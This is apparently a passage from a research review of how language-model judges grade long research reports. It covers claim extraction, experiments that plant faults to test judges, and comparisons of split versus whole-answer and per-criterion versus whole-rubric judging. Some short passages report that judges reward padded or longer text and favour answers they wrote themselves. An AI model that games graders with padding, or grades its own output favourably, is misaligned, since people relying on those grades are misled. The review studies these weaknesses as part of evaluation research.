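Current models can identify many links without special training. On the parliamentary debates, large reasoning models given no labelled examples did better on new data than smaller models trained specifically for the task. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a text into a graph with links for support, attacks on a claim, and attacks on the step between a premise and a claim. The researchers checked it by hand on textbook arguments and then ran it on standard datasets. They describe its recovery of the arguments' structure as adequate and its performance on the datasets as reasonable.

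Textbook arguments are usually short, and authors often choose them because their structure is clear. Research reports are harder to analyse, in ways that tend to cause errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, points out that classifying an argument means recognising unstated premises and fine distinctions between support, attack and neutrality. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) found that models were good at picking out individual phrases in opinionated text but became much less reliable as the relations between the phrases grew more complex. If the same is true of arguments, an extracted tree could contain the right claims in the wrong places.

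### Comparing human and model arguments

A match between two trees should depend on the content of their nodes, which the reconstruction test did not take into account. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Beyond Verdicts*, using 84 false health claims that cite real studies. Each claim had a published expert review explaining the mistake. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B also judged the claims and explained their verdicts.

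GPT-5 then turned the explanations into graphs. Each graph runs from the study's context and findings, through a premise, to a named fallacy such as hasty generalization. The researchers split the graphs into sub-graphs, one for each type of fallacy. A model's sub-graph matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and three model judges rated the content similar enough.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Sub-graphs | Matched the expert's | Accepted in total |
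|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 12% | 87% |

The last column also includes sub-graphs that didn't match but passed a separate check. To pass, a sub-graph had to be supported by the cited study, be relevant to the claim, and give enough reason to call the claim false. For a claim about hydroxychloroquine, for example, the expert named only hasty generalization. The model's output included that fallacy and an objection that the claim left out relevant evidence. This extra objection passed the check.

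A low match with one expert's graph is therefore weak evidence that an argument is bad. It isn't evidence of bad extraction, because the expert and the models wrote different explanations. Part of the mismatch also comes from the labels, since the models agreed only moderately with one another about which fallacy a claim contained (kappas of 0.43 to 0.51).

The acceptance rates are probably too high. One of the researchers rechecked the components that had failed the check against the study but not those that had passed, so the recheck could only raise the rates. The researcher also knew which model had written each component. According to the results table, the recheck raised the share of sub-graphs that didn't match but had support in the study by 12 to 31.5 percentage points, but the paper's discussion gives the increase as 5 to 19 points.

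Ghafoor and colleagues tested the extraction separately. A person and GPT-5 each converted the same 84 explanations into graphs, and the researchers report strong agreement between the two sets. But the prompt limited each explanation to three to ten sentences, and each graph followed a fixed pattern. A research report with hundreds of claims and no fixed pattern is much harder to convert.

### What the remedies cost

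The simplest remedy is to discard any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. When Wanner and colleagues did this, their most thorough splitter lost only 1.2 of its 43.5 claims per biography. The range of average scores across the prompted methods rose from 33.0–35.3% to 35.6–38.0%. The gap between the highest and lowest stayed almost the same, so filtering didn't make the score less dependent on the splitter.

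Filters also make mistakes. In the hand-checked medical answers, Core removed 9 of MedScore's 28 valid claims and 4 of its 11 invalid ones, about a third of each. Even a perfect filter can only delete claims. It would remove the recommendation to see a specialist because the condition was missing, but it wouldn't restore the condition, so nobody would check that advice.

Extracting only verifiable claims has a similar drawback. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues also tested the methods on health answers from ordinary Yahoo! Answers users, and VeriScore found no claims in 54% of them. Some of these answers, such as the single word "powder", contained nothing to check. But when the researchers penalised each method for returning nothing from an answer that contained checkable information, VeriScore's score fell from 82% to 47%, while MedScore's fell only from 65% to 63%.

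Another remedy is to copy the report's words exactly. Ghafoor and colleagues required GPT-5 to do this, and software can easily confirm that a copied passage appears in the text. Copying prevents invented wording but leaves pronouns unresolved, so the leaf about running costs would still begin with "It". As a compromise, the extraction prompt in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) keeps the original wording where possible and adds only the context a claim needs to make sense by itself.

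Copying a claim's wording doesn't capture conditions stated elsewhere in the report. Wu and colleagues store each claim with its conditions, including definitions that apply to a whole table. Stating the condition in a separate node isn't enough, since a judge could check the claim without seeing that node. Wu and colleagues also forbid the extractor to treat the user's question as one of the report's claims.

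A grader can avoid errors in splitting claims by checking each claim whole. The best of seven fact-checking models compared in *DecMetrics* scored 74.7% on whole claims, 73.3% when GPT-4 split them and 72.4% when Huang's own model did. Some of the weaker models scored about a point higher with GPT-4's splits. Huang blames the losses on the strict rule used to combine the verdicts. But a verdict against a whole claim doesn't show which part is wrong.

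The splitter can also be trained together with the checker. Magomere and colleagues did this with a fairly small model and reached an average macro-F1 of 71.8%, compared with 65.5% for FActScore's prompt. Their model produced about 8 sub-claims per text, and FActScore's prompt produced 23. But the training signal has to include more than the checker's success. When they rewarded the model only for correct formatting and for helping the checker reach the right verdict, it split sentences less finely, and its macro-F1 on an unfamiliar dataset fell from 68.6% before training to 64.9%.

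These remedies mostly improve claims and do little for links. To measure how much bad links affect the grades, a grader could copy *VetScore*'s approach by correcting the links in a sample of trees by hand, regrading, and comparing the results. At least two people should make the corrections independently, because trained annotators often disagree.

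## Experiments that plant a known fault in a report

Even if a claim tree matches its report, the judge may not notice when the report gets worse. To test this, researchers introduce one fault into a report and have the judge score both versions. In the bus report, they could change the service life in B3 from 14 years to 8 and change nothing else. Eight years of savings come to $240,000, which doesn't cover the extra $300,000 in purchase price, so the report no longer supports its own claim about cost. Because the researchers know which version is worse, they can check the judge's scores without relying on anyone's preference. They can test human experts the same way.

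The alternative to planting faults is to compare reports that different systems wrote, but then somebody has to decide which is better. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) took most of those decisions from two language models that scored the reports with rubrics. Human reviewers then removed cases where they completely disagreed with the models. A judge can therefore do well on this test by agreeing with other language models. Whole reports also differ in many ways at once, so a judge can pick the better one without noticing any particular fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better report in 82% of the pairs but caught only 24.5% of the faults planted in reports in the experiment described next. The two tests have different formats, which may explain some of the gap.

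### One fault at a time

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on 472 pairs from AI research agents, which search, use tools and then write a report. In 200 pairs, the fault is in the final report. In the rest, it is in the agent's trace, which records its reasoning and searches: 140 pairs have a fault in the reasoning and 132 have one in the use of tools. There are 17 types of fault, and these are some of the edits to reports:

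- Fabrication: a sentence about fertilising crops with selenate now names selenite, a different selenium compound.
- Wrong citation: two neighbouring sentences swap their citations.
- Incoherence: advice on modelling traffic congestion now pairs each situation with the model meant for the other one.
- Incomplete coverage: a short summary replaces an explanation of how an investment model works.
- Poor expression: "admits" becomes "admit" after a singular subject.

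A language model made each edit from a definition of the fault and left the surrounding text unchanged. Automatic filters removed malformed pairs, and two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked the rest. They confirmed that the damaged version had the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit hadn't introduced another major fault. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86. The originals can contain other faults, but both versions share them, so they shouldn't affect the comparison much.

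Some of the right answers still depend on judgment. A busy reader, for example, might prefer the short summary to the full explanation, whereas anyone can verify that a citation has moved. One published example is also flawed. In a trace about tax rates, the editor inserted an invented study in the middle of the phrase "U.S. federal taxes", which left two broken sentences. A judge could mark that version down for its grammar without noticing that the study was invented.

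### What counts as catching a fault

In the main test, each judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a higher score. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that notices nothing and gives both versions the same score gets 0% rather than 50%. This makes the results harder to interpret than ordinary accuracy figures.

Random variation can also produce successes. If a judge can't see the fault but its scores vary slightly from one reading to the next, the original will come out ahead in about half the pairs that don't tie. Its expected accuracy is

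(1 − share of ties) ÷ 2.

Such a judge would score 35% if 30% of pairs were tied, and 47.5% if 5% were. Ties are probably common here, because the scores are averages of a few whole numbers. So the better judges probably detected some of the faults, but we can't tell how many from accuracy alone.

The table gives the overall results for seven of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
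|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The highest score in each column is also the highest among all 14 judges, so no judge exceeded 55% in any category. No judge was best in every category. GPT-OSS-120B led on reasoning but caught only about half as many tool faults as GPT-5.3-Codex. Its one-point deficit on reports is only two of the 200 pairs, so it means little. Qwen3-32B did not score the original higher in any of the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score in most of them.

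Results for individual types of fault vary even more. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, but only 37% of the cases where the agent cited the wrong source or stated something no source contained. The second kind matters more for grading reports, since a judge has to compare the claim with its source to find the fault.

Low accuracy doesn't always mean bad judgment. If a long report gets 8 out of 10, adding a single grammar mistake is no reason to give it 7, so a tie is sensible. A tie on the altered bus report would be a failure, because the fault defeats one of its three main arguments. The success rule treats both ties the same way. The judges are also from May 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

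### Whole reports and single passages

The researchers also compared holistic judging with fine-grained judging, in which the judge scores one step of the trace or one passage of the report. They tried both with and without a rubric, which here is a short list of dimensions, such as relevance and quality, that the judge scores separately. Each cell of the table shows the holistic figure first and the fine-grained figure second.

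| Judge | Trace, rubric | Trace, no rubric | Report, rubric | Report, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% / 20.0% | 3.6% / 25.7% | 14.5% / 34.0% | 10.5% / 25.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% / 21.4% | 0.0% / 34.3% | 39.5% / 45.5% | 14.5% / 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% / 55.7% | 22.9% / 56.4% | 38.0% / 55.3% | 32.0% / 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% / 55.4% | 25.0% / 55.7% | 32.5% / 56.9% | 12.5% / 23.2% |

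The holistic trace figures with a rubric match the earlier results for reasoning, so tool use seems to be excluded.

Fine-grained judging did better in all 16 comparisons, by 2.8 to 34.3 percentage points. But the design gave it a large advantage. For traces, the fine-grained judge received the steps so far and scored only the next one, which was the step the editor had changed, so it never had to find the fault. The results show that judges recognise faults better when someone points them to the right passage.

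A grader of a real report has no such help and must score every part. Suppose a report has 20 parts, and a planted fault lowers the score of one part by a full point. The average falls by only 0.05. If each part's score varies randomly between readings with a standard deviation of 0.3, the damaged version will get the higher average about 30% of the time, even though the grader recognises the fault.

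Rubrics helped all four judges with reports, whether they read the whole text or one passage. The largest gain was 33.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro's fine-grained judgments. Averaging several scores produces fewer ties than using a single score, which may account for part of the gain. But with traces, rubrics raised accuracy in only one of eight comparisons and lowered it in six. The researchers suggest that weaker judges struggle to score several dimensions at once over a long trace.

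Holistic and fine-grained judging also missed different faults. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, holistic judging tended to miss local faults, such as a search that repeats earlier work, a claim stripped of its evidence, poor wording or a thin explanation. Fine-grained judging was weaker on faults that depend on context. In one example, an agent's note explained why its first search had failed and what to try next. The edited note only restated the goal, but it reads well enough by itself. Passages that drift off topic caused the same difficulty. These results don't fit the claim in the paper's introduction that fine-grained judging helps most with large structural failures.

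The most accurate settings, in which the judge saw both versions together and reasoned before answering, were among the most expensive. Accuracy fell, especially for traces, when the judge had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven damaged versions. A developer who uses a judge to choose the best of several drafts should therefore expect more mistakes than the results for single pairs suggest.

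### Revisions that improve a report or leave it equally good

Wu and colleagues took one report for each of their 40 questions and made a better, a worse and an equally good revision of it. The equally good revisions show whether the judge also lowers scores for harmless changes, which a test with only damaged reports can't show. Three reviewers assessed the editing plans, an AI system carried them out, and a further human review confirmed that all 120 revisions had turned out as planned. The edits mostly changed the analysis, the synthesis, the presentation and how claims were qualified. They kept the factual material, so the test doesn't measure whether the judge can spot false statements.

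Each method scored the original and the revision. A difference larger than a threshold counted as an improvement or a degradation, and any other result counted as no change. The table covers the 119 revisions that all four methods scored. "Separate scoring" uses the same criteria as the full method but scores each report alone. RACE, an existing method, scores a report relative to a reference report. "Original protocols" are those of the benchmarks that supplied the questions.

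| Method | Improvements recognised | Degradations recognised | Equivalents recognised | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.0% | 47.5% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Separate scoring | 15.0% | 35.0% | 74.4% | 37.8% |
| RACE | 30.0% | 50.0% | 43.6% | 40.8% |
| Original protocols | 52.5% | 40.0% | 15.4% | 34.1% |

Random guessing among the three labels would give a macro-F1 of about 33%, so only the full method did much better than chance. It classified 77 revisions correctly, compared with 49 for separate scoring, and improvements account for 26 of the 28 additional correct classifications. The full method still missed more than half of the degradations and recognised one fewer than RACE did.

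These figures are probably somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise its macro-F1 on the same 119 revisions, and a threshold chosen in advance would probably do worse. All the methods had this advantage, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The gap also doesn't show that claim graphs help, because the full method has the further advantage of comparing reports directly. A judge that sees both versions can notice an improvement too small to change a score on a 1-to-5 scale.

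A second analysis asked whether each method recognised the change in the particular dimension that the edit targeted.

| Dimension | Full method | Separate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Reasoning | 32 of 56 | 27 of 56 |
| Synthesis | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Evidence | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Responsiveness | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Readability accounts for 15 of the full method's 20 extra successes, and the method judges readability from the original text, not the claim graph. On the other dimensions combined, the full method was right 49 times out of 98 and separate scoring was right 44 times, which is weak evidence that the graph helps.

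### Missing reasons and extra words

Zhao and colleagues planted faults in reasoning and also tested whether judges reward changes that add nothing. They sampled 300 reports and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them in two ways. One version damaged one dimension of the report's logic, for example by removing the reason that connects a cause to its effect. The other kept the argument and changed only the presentation. Two annotators screened the rewrites and kept only those that affected nothing beyond the intended target, changed as little as possible and were neither trivial nor absurd.

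The two tests treat ties in opposite ways. A judge fails if it rates the damaged version equal to the original on the damaged dimension, because it missed the fault, but passes if it rates a padded version equal to the original, because the padding added nothing. This makes more sense than a single rule for all ties, but it means the two tests' failure rates can't be compared directly.

Zhao and colleagues chart the failure rates without giving exact figures. The chart's scales go up to 60% for planted faults and 80% for changes in presentation, so some effects were probably large. DeepSeek-V3 did worst on nearly every type of planted fault, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max did much better.

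OpenAI's o3 had particular trouble with missing reasons and with breaks between neighbouring sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason fills such gaps itself. Suppose the bus report explained that asthma admissions fell on similar streets after diesel buses stopped running there, and someone deleted that sentence. A judge could supply its own reason for blaming the buses and find nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

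They also measured whether a judge lowered its rating only on the damaged dimension. o3 did best on this measure, even though it missed more faults than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro on several dimensions. Qwen3-Max caught many faults but tended to lower its ratings on undamaged dimensions too. A judge can therefore be good at noticing that a report has a fault but bad at identifying which dimension is affected. For a person who uses the verdicts to decide what to recheck, this weakness may matter more than missing some faults.

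Of the presentation changes, extra length misled judges most consistently, although the longer versions only repeated points in different words. Adding headings and numbering, or labelling existing statements as "evidence", also misled some judges. More cautious wording had the least effect. Padding can therefore raise a report's grade even when the judge doesn't count nodes.

### A judge trained for logic

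Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, LogicJudge, starting from a fairly small open model. The training labels came from o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept a pair of reports only if all three models chose the same winner regardless of which report came first.

LogicJudge was relatively resistant to both kinds of rewriting, and it usually lowered its rating on the right dimension. Its main weaknesses were that it preferred longer versions and tended to miss incoherence between sentences. This incoherence often arises when a condition or the scope of a claim shifts over several sentences, none of which is clearly wrong. The training labels included only brief explanations and didn't mark the sentences responsible, which may be why LogicJudge didn't learn to find them.

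It also agreed with human experts slightly more often than any other judge in the comparison. A judge got credit only if it chose the experts' winner in both orders of presentation.

| Source of the questions | Pairs | LogicJudge | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | 102 | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Zhihu | 1,170 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Quora | 300 | 73.0% | 71.3% |

LogicJudge leads by only one pair on the research benchmarks. Its advantage is mainly its consistency, since no single alternative came second on all three sources. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 68.6% on the research benchmarks but only 34.0% on Quora.

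### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A planted fault is usually single and local, while a natural one may not be in any particular sentence. Zhao and colleagues found a report on Chinese society that divided households into nine classes and gave each a plausible share, but the shares added up to more than 100%. To find this fault, a judge has to add up figures from several paragraphs. *Time to REFLECT* describes a report that was supposed to compare countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas but was almost entirely about West Germany and Japan, a fault that a checker could miss while approving every sentence.

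Research on computer chip design provides direct evidence that planted faults can be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware code. On the same designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operation. The real bugs were in code written to look right, which may have made them harder to see. Reports differ from code, and the edits above are often subtler than a changed operation, so the difference may not be the same size for reports.

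Natural faults can also be easier to see than planted ones. One report on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons contained nonsense such as "liberated liberated free liberated", which any judge should notice. A judge that catches 47.5% of planted faults may therefore catch a higher or lower share of the faults in ordinary reports.

The *RTLReviewBench* reviewers also rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs. A test that only compares damaged reports with their originals would miss this, because the judge never has to decide whether a report is acceptable. Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring false alarms by using equally good revisions, but they too measure changes in a score.

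Faults in the test material are another risk. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test of judges in which a limit on output length had silently cut off some of the texts, creating a false effect. Larger samples, a replication and two further checks all made the effect look more convincing. The researchers found the error only by reading the texts.

Asking for the location of a fault would make lucky successes less likely. *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers and counts a model as successful only if it picks out text that corresponds to the inserted error. A language model judges whether the text corresponds, and that judgment can also be wrong.

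For some claims, a program is a better checker than a language model. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in material behind research claims and gave the same evidence to a program and two language-model judges. The program caught all 553 faults. One judge caught 61.8%, and the other, which had a calculator, caught 57.7%, partly because it failed to finish some cases. A program could also check the cost calculation in the bus report, but it couldn't determine whether asthma admissions are a good reason to blame the buses.

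None of the three main experiments computed a grade from an extracted claim tree. Researchers could test this kind of grading by planting faults at known nodes and links, extracting the tree again and recording which verdicts change. For the altered bus report, B3 and B should fail while the verdicts on A and C stay the same. The test should also include faults spread over several nodes, such as shares that add up to more than 100%, because a judge that checks one node at a time is likely to miss them.

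## Controlled comparisons of split and whole-answer judging

To find out whether splitting itself helps, researchers can give one judge the same texts and change only the instructions. Zhang did this with short answers. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, and replies in a single call with one of three verdicts: supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that leaves out part of the reference should count as partially supported. There were four instructions:

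- Split the answer: list the answer's claims and check each one against the reference.
- Judge it whole: assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- Split the reference: list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Split both: make both lists and check in both directions.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite followed all four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed only the first two.

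### Three datasets with constructed labels

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three public datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with a misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions, so a full answer must cover several readings. Each QAMPARI question has a list of correct answers.

Each dataset has 400 rows, two per question. In one row, the answer is an exact copy of the reference and is labeled "supported". In the other, TruthfulQA has a wrong answer labeled "unsupported", while ASQA and QAMPARI have only the first half of the expected answers, labeled "partially supported". Judges got 94% to 100% of the exact copies right under every instruction, so the differences come mainly from the other rows.

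| Dataset | Judge | Split the answer | Judge it whole | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | | |
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
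| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | | |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 99.5% | | |

On ASQA, judging the answer whole beat splitting it by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points, because splitting an answer doesn't reveal what it omits. Splitting the reference beat judging the answer whole by a further 12.5 to 21.3 points. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, 46.5% when it judged the answer whole and 87% when it split the reference. But this test suits reference splitting unusually well, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by leaving out expected content, and a judge that splits the reference checks whether each piece of expected content is present.

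Omissions from a list are easier to see. Judging whole answers on QAMPARI was already over 99% accurate, so splitting the reference could barely improve accuracy.

On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than judging it whole, though the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Sonnet. One question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. According to the reference, this depends on the country, but the answer given was "the right." Opus rated this answer unsupported after splitting it, but partially supported when judging it whole. Zhang suggests that checking claims one by one helps a judge detect contradictions, but didn't test this.

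Splitting both didn't combine the strengths of the two methods. On ASQA, it ranked between judging whole and splitting the reference for all three judges, and it used the most tokens on every dataset. The table shows each method's token use relative to judging whole.

| Method | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 3–8% fewer | 16–19% more | 42–61% more |
| Split the reference | 2–10% fewer | 28–29% more | 63–69% more |
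| Split both | 18–29% more | 71–74% more | 112–146% more |

### A correct answer that is incomplete

One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference says that it started on 28 July 1923, but that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The answer gives only the first date. Opus reached these verdicts:

- Split the answer: supported. The answer makes one claim, and the reference confirms it.
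- Judge it whole: partially supported. The judge wrote that the date was correct but that the start date of the arch was missing.
- Split the reference: partially supported. The reference gives two dates, and the answer covers one of them.

Zhang doesn't give a verdict for splitting both the answer and the reference. The judge would have had an answer list with no faults and a reference list with a gap. Opus recognised 80% of the incomplete ASQA answers with both lists and 95% with the reference list alone, so adding the faultless list may sometimes cause it to miss the gap.

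When Opus judged the answer whole, it also called the missing date supplementary and gave the answer 4 out of 5. Someone who only wanted to know when construction started would probably be satisfied with this answer, so "partially supported" may not be the right label.

### A looser standard reverses the ranking

Zhang relabelled 60 of the rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, this time asking only whether the answer was factually correct. The new labels matched the originals on 51 rows. The other nine were all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang now accepted. One correctly said that the states had ratified the 13th Amendment by 6 December 1865 but omitted the date of its passage, which the question hadn't asked for.

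The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct under the original labels and then under the looser ones.

| Judge | Split the answer | Judge it whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53, then 54 | 55, then 52 | 59, then 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49, then 54 | 50, then 53 | 56, then 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48, then 55 | 50, then 53 | 55, then 52 |

Under the looser labels, splitting the reference fell from first to last for every judge, although the verdicts were the same. Opus lost nine points because it had called all nine disputed answers incomplete. The looser labels are only weak evidence for splitting the answer, since it leads judging the answer whole by just one or two rows. One person also made all the labels and may have seen the judges' verdicts. But the labels show that a method's measured accuracy depends on whether omissions are penalised.

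Neither standard is quite right for a research report. Leaving battery replacement out of the bus report could reverse its conclusion, while leaving out the year the depot opened would not affect it. The strict labels penalise both omissions and the loose labels penalise neither.

Splitting the reference also did worse with GPT-4.1 and Gemini as judges on answers that Zhang hadn't cut from the reference. Opus and Sonnet each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang used every answer twice, once in full and once shortened. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. However, the labels, which treat full answers as complete and shortened ones as incomplete, contain many errors. Some full answers were incomplete, and 25 of the 100 shortened answers had lost nothing. Against these labels, splitting the reference was less accurate than judging the answer whole by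 7.5 points with GPT-4.1 and 5.5 points with Gemini, but 1 point more accurate with Opus. A grader who checks reports against a single reference answer may well have the same problem.

All these answers are far shorter than research reports. ASQA calls averaged between 410 and 852 tokens, including the instructions, the reference and the judge's reply, while a 10,000-word report would take over 10,000 tokens by itself. A judge can easily take in a two-sentence answer but may overlook passages in a long report. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges recognised planted faults better in single passages than in whole reports. Zhang's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to reports.

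### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

A judge can also split the rubric and leave the answer whole. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is mainly about a cheaper kind of judge, but it also tests three language models on two ways of applying a rubric. In one, the model gets the text and a single criterion in each request. In the other, it gets the whole rubric and returns all its verdicts in one reply. The models gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts that people had already rated.

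The table shows the accuracy with the whole rubric minus the accuracy with one criterion at a time, in percentage points.

| Texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Health advice from chatbots (HealthBench) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
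| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

The whole rubric did better in 13 comparisons and worse in 11. Only the two large gains on essays remained significant after the researchers corrected for making 27 comparisons. Without the essays, each model's overall difference was between −0.7 and +1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

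Even on essays, much of the gain could come from more lenient grading rather than better reading. When Luna graded one criterion at a time, it matched the human score exactly in only 14% of cases, mostly because it graded too harshly. With the whole rubric, its average score rose from 1.28 levels below the human one to 1.05 below. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

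Individual verdicts differed more than the averages. The two methods disagreed in 12% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. But 7% to 14% of verdicts also changed when the researchers repeated the same whole-rubric requests for a sample of texts, so a good part of the difference is ordinary variation between runs. Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

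The usual argument for separate requests is that they reduce the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of a text influences its scores for particular qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect on practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which gives each essay five scores. It used a statistical model to adjust for essay quality, then measured how strongly a judge's five scores were still correlated. Across six cheaper models, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each score had its own request. Separate requests could therefore help a writer who wants to know which part of a report to fix, even if they don't make the overall grade more accurate.

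Judging one criterion at a time may also slightly increase judges' bias towards answers they wrote themselves. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this increase in a test using instructions that a program can check, such as not to use commas. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes a failure easier to explain away.

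A criterion, like an extracted claim, can also lose its context. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) gave judges answers that broke known criteria and asked them to identify those criteria. In all six settings, judges did better when each criterion came with its full path through the rubric tree than when they had a flat list. DeepSeek V4 Flash exactly diagnosed 30.8% of answers with one broken criterion when it had the paths, up from 26.8% with the flat list. In the bus rubric, the path "costs, battery replacement" shows that the judge should look for a price and not a recycling plan. Using the tree to save work was riskier, because a judge that checks "costs" first and sees no problem never checks the items below it and misses any fault there.

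Having good criteria may matter more than how the judge goes through them. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a model compared 2,000 pairs of search-result sets and agreed with people 79.3% of the time with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Removing the finer sub-criteria lowered agreement by 5 points. Shen and colleagues' results on generated criteria show that bad criteria can make judging worse.

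### Essays with one score or several

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared the scores of five open models with human scores. One set of essays had a single overall score, and two sets had separate scores for traits such as grammar and organisation. The prompts contained either the names of the traits and the scale, or the full scoring guidelines. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, whose scores agreed best with the human scores. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

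| Essays | Human scores | Names and scale only | Full guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (24,728 essays) | One overall | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| ELLIPSE (6,482 essays) | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| DREsS (8,487 essays) | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |

Agreement was highest for the single score, but this part of the comparison isn't controlled, because the sets contain different essays and use different scales. Agreement also varied widely by trait. With the short prompt, agreement on cohesion in ELLIPSE was 0.566, higher than for the single score in ASAP 2.0, while agreement on grammar was 0.203. The model scored grammar about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale. A low average for trait scores can come from a few traits that the model grades too harshly, so it isn't good evidence against splitting a grade into traits.

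The comparison of prompts is better controlled, since each model scored the same essays with both the short prompt and the full guidelines. The full guidelines improved agreement on the single score for all five models. For trait scores, the short prompt did better in seven of ten comparisons, the guidelines did better in two, and one was a tie. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, which is plausible but untested. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle long guidelines better.

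### Effects of wording and reply format

Wording could also explain some of Zhang's results, because the prompt for judging the whole answer mentions completeness and the main prompt for splitting it doesn't. Zhang wrote two more versions of each prompt and tried them on 50 ASQA rows. Changing the wording made less difference than changing the method. Opus scored 78% with all three splitting prompts, including one that explicitly asked about completeness, and 88% to 94% with the three whole-answer prompts.

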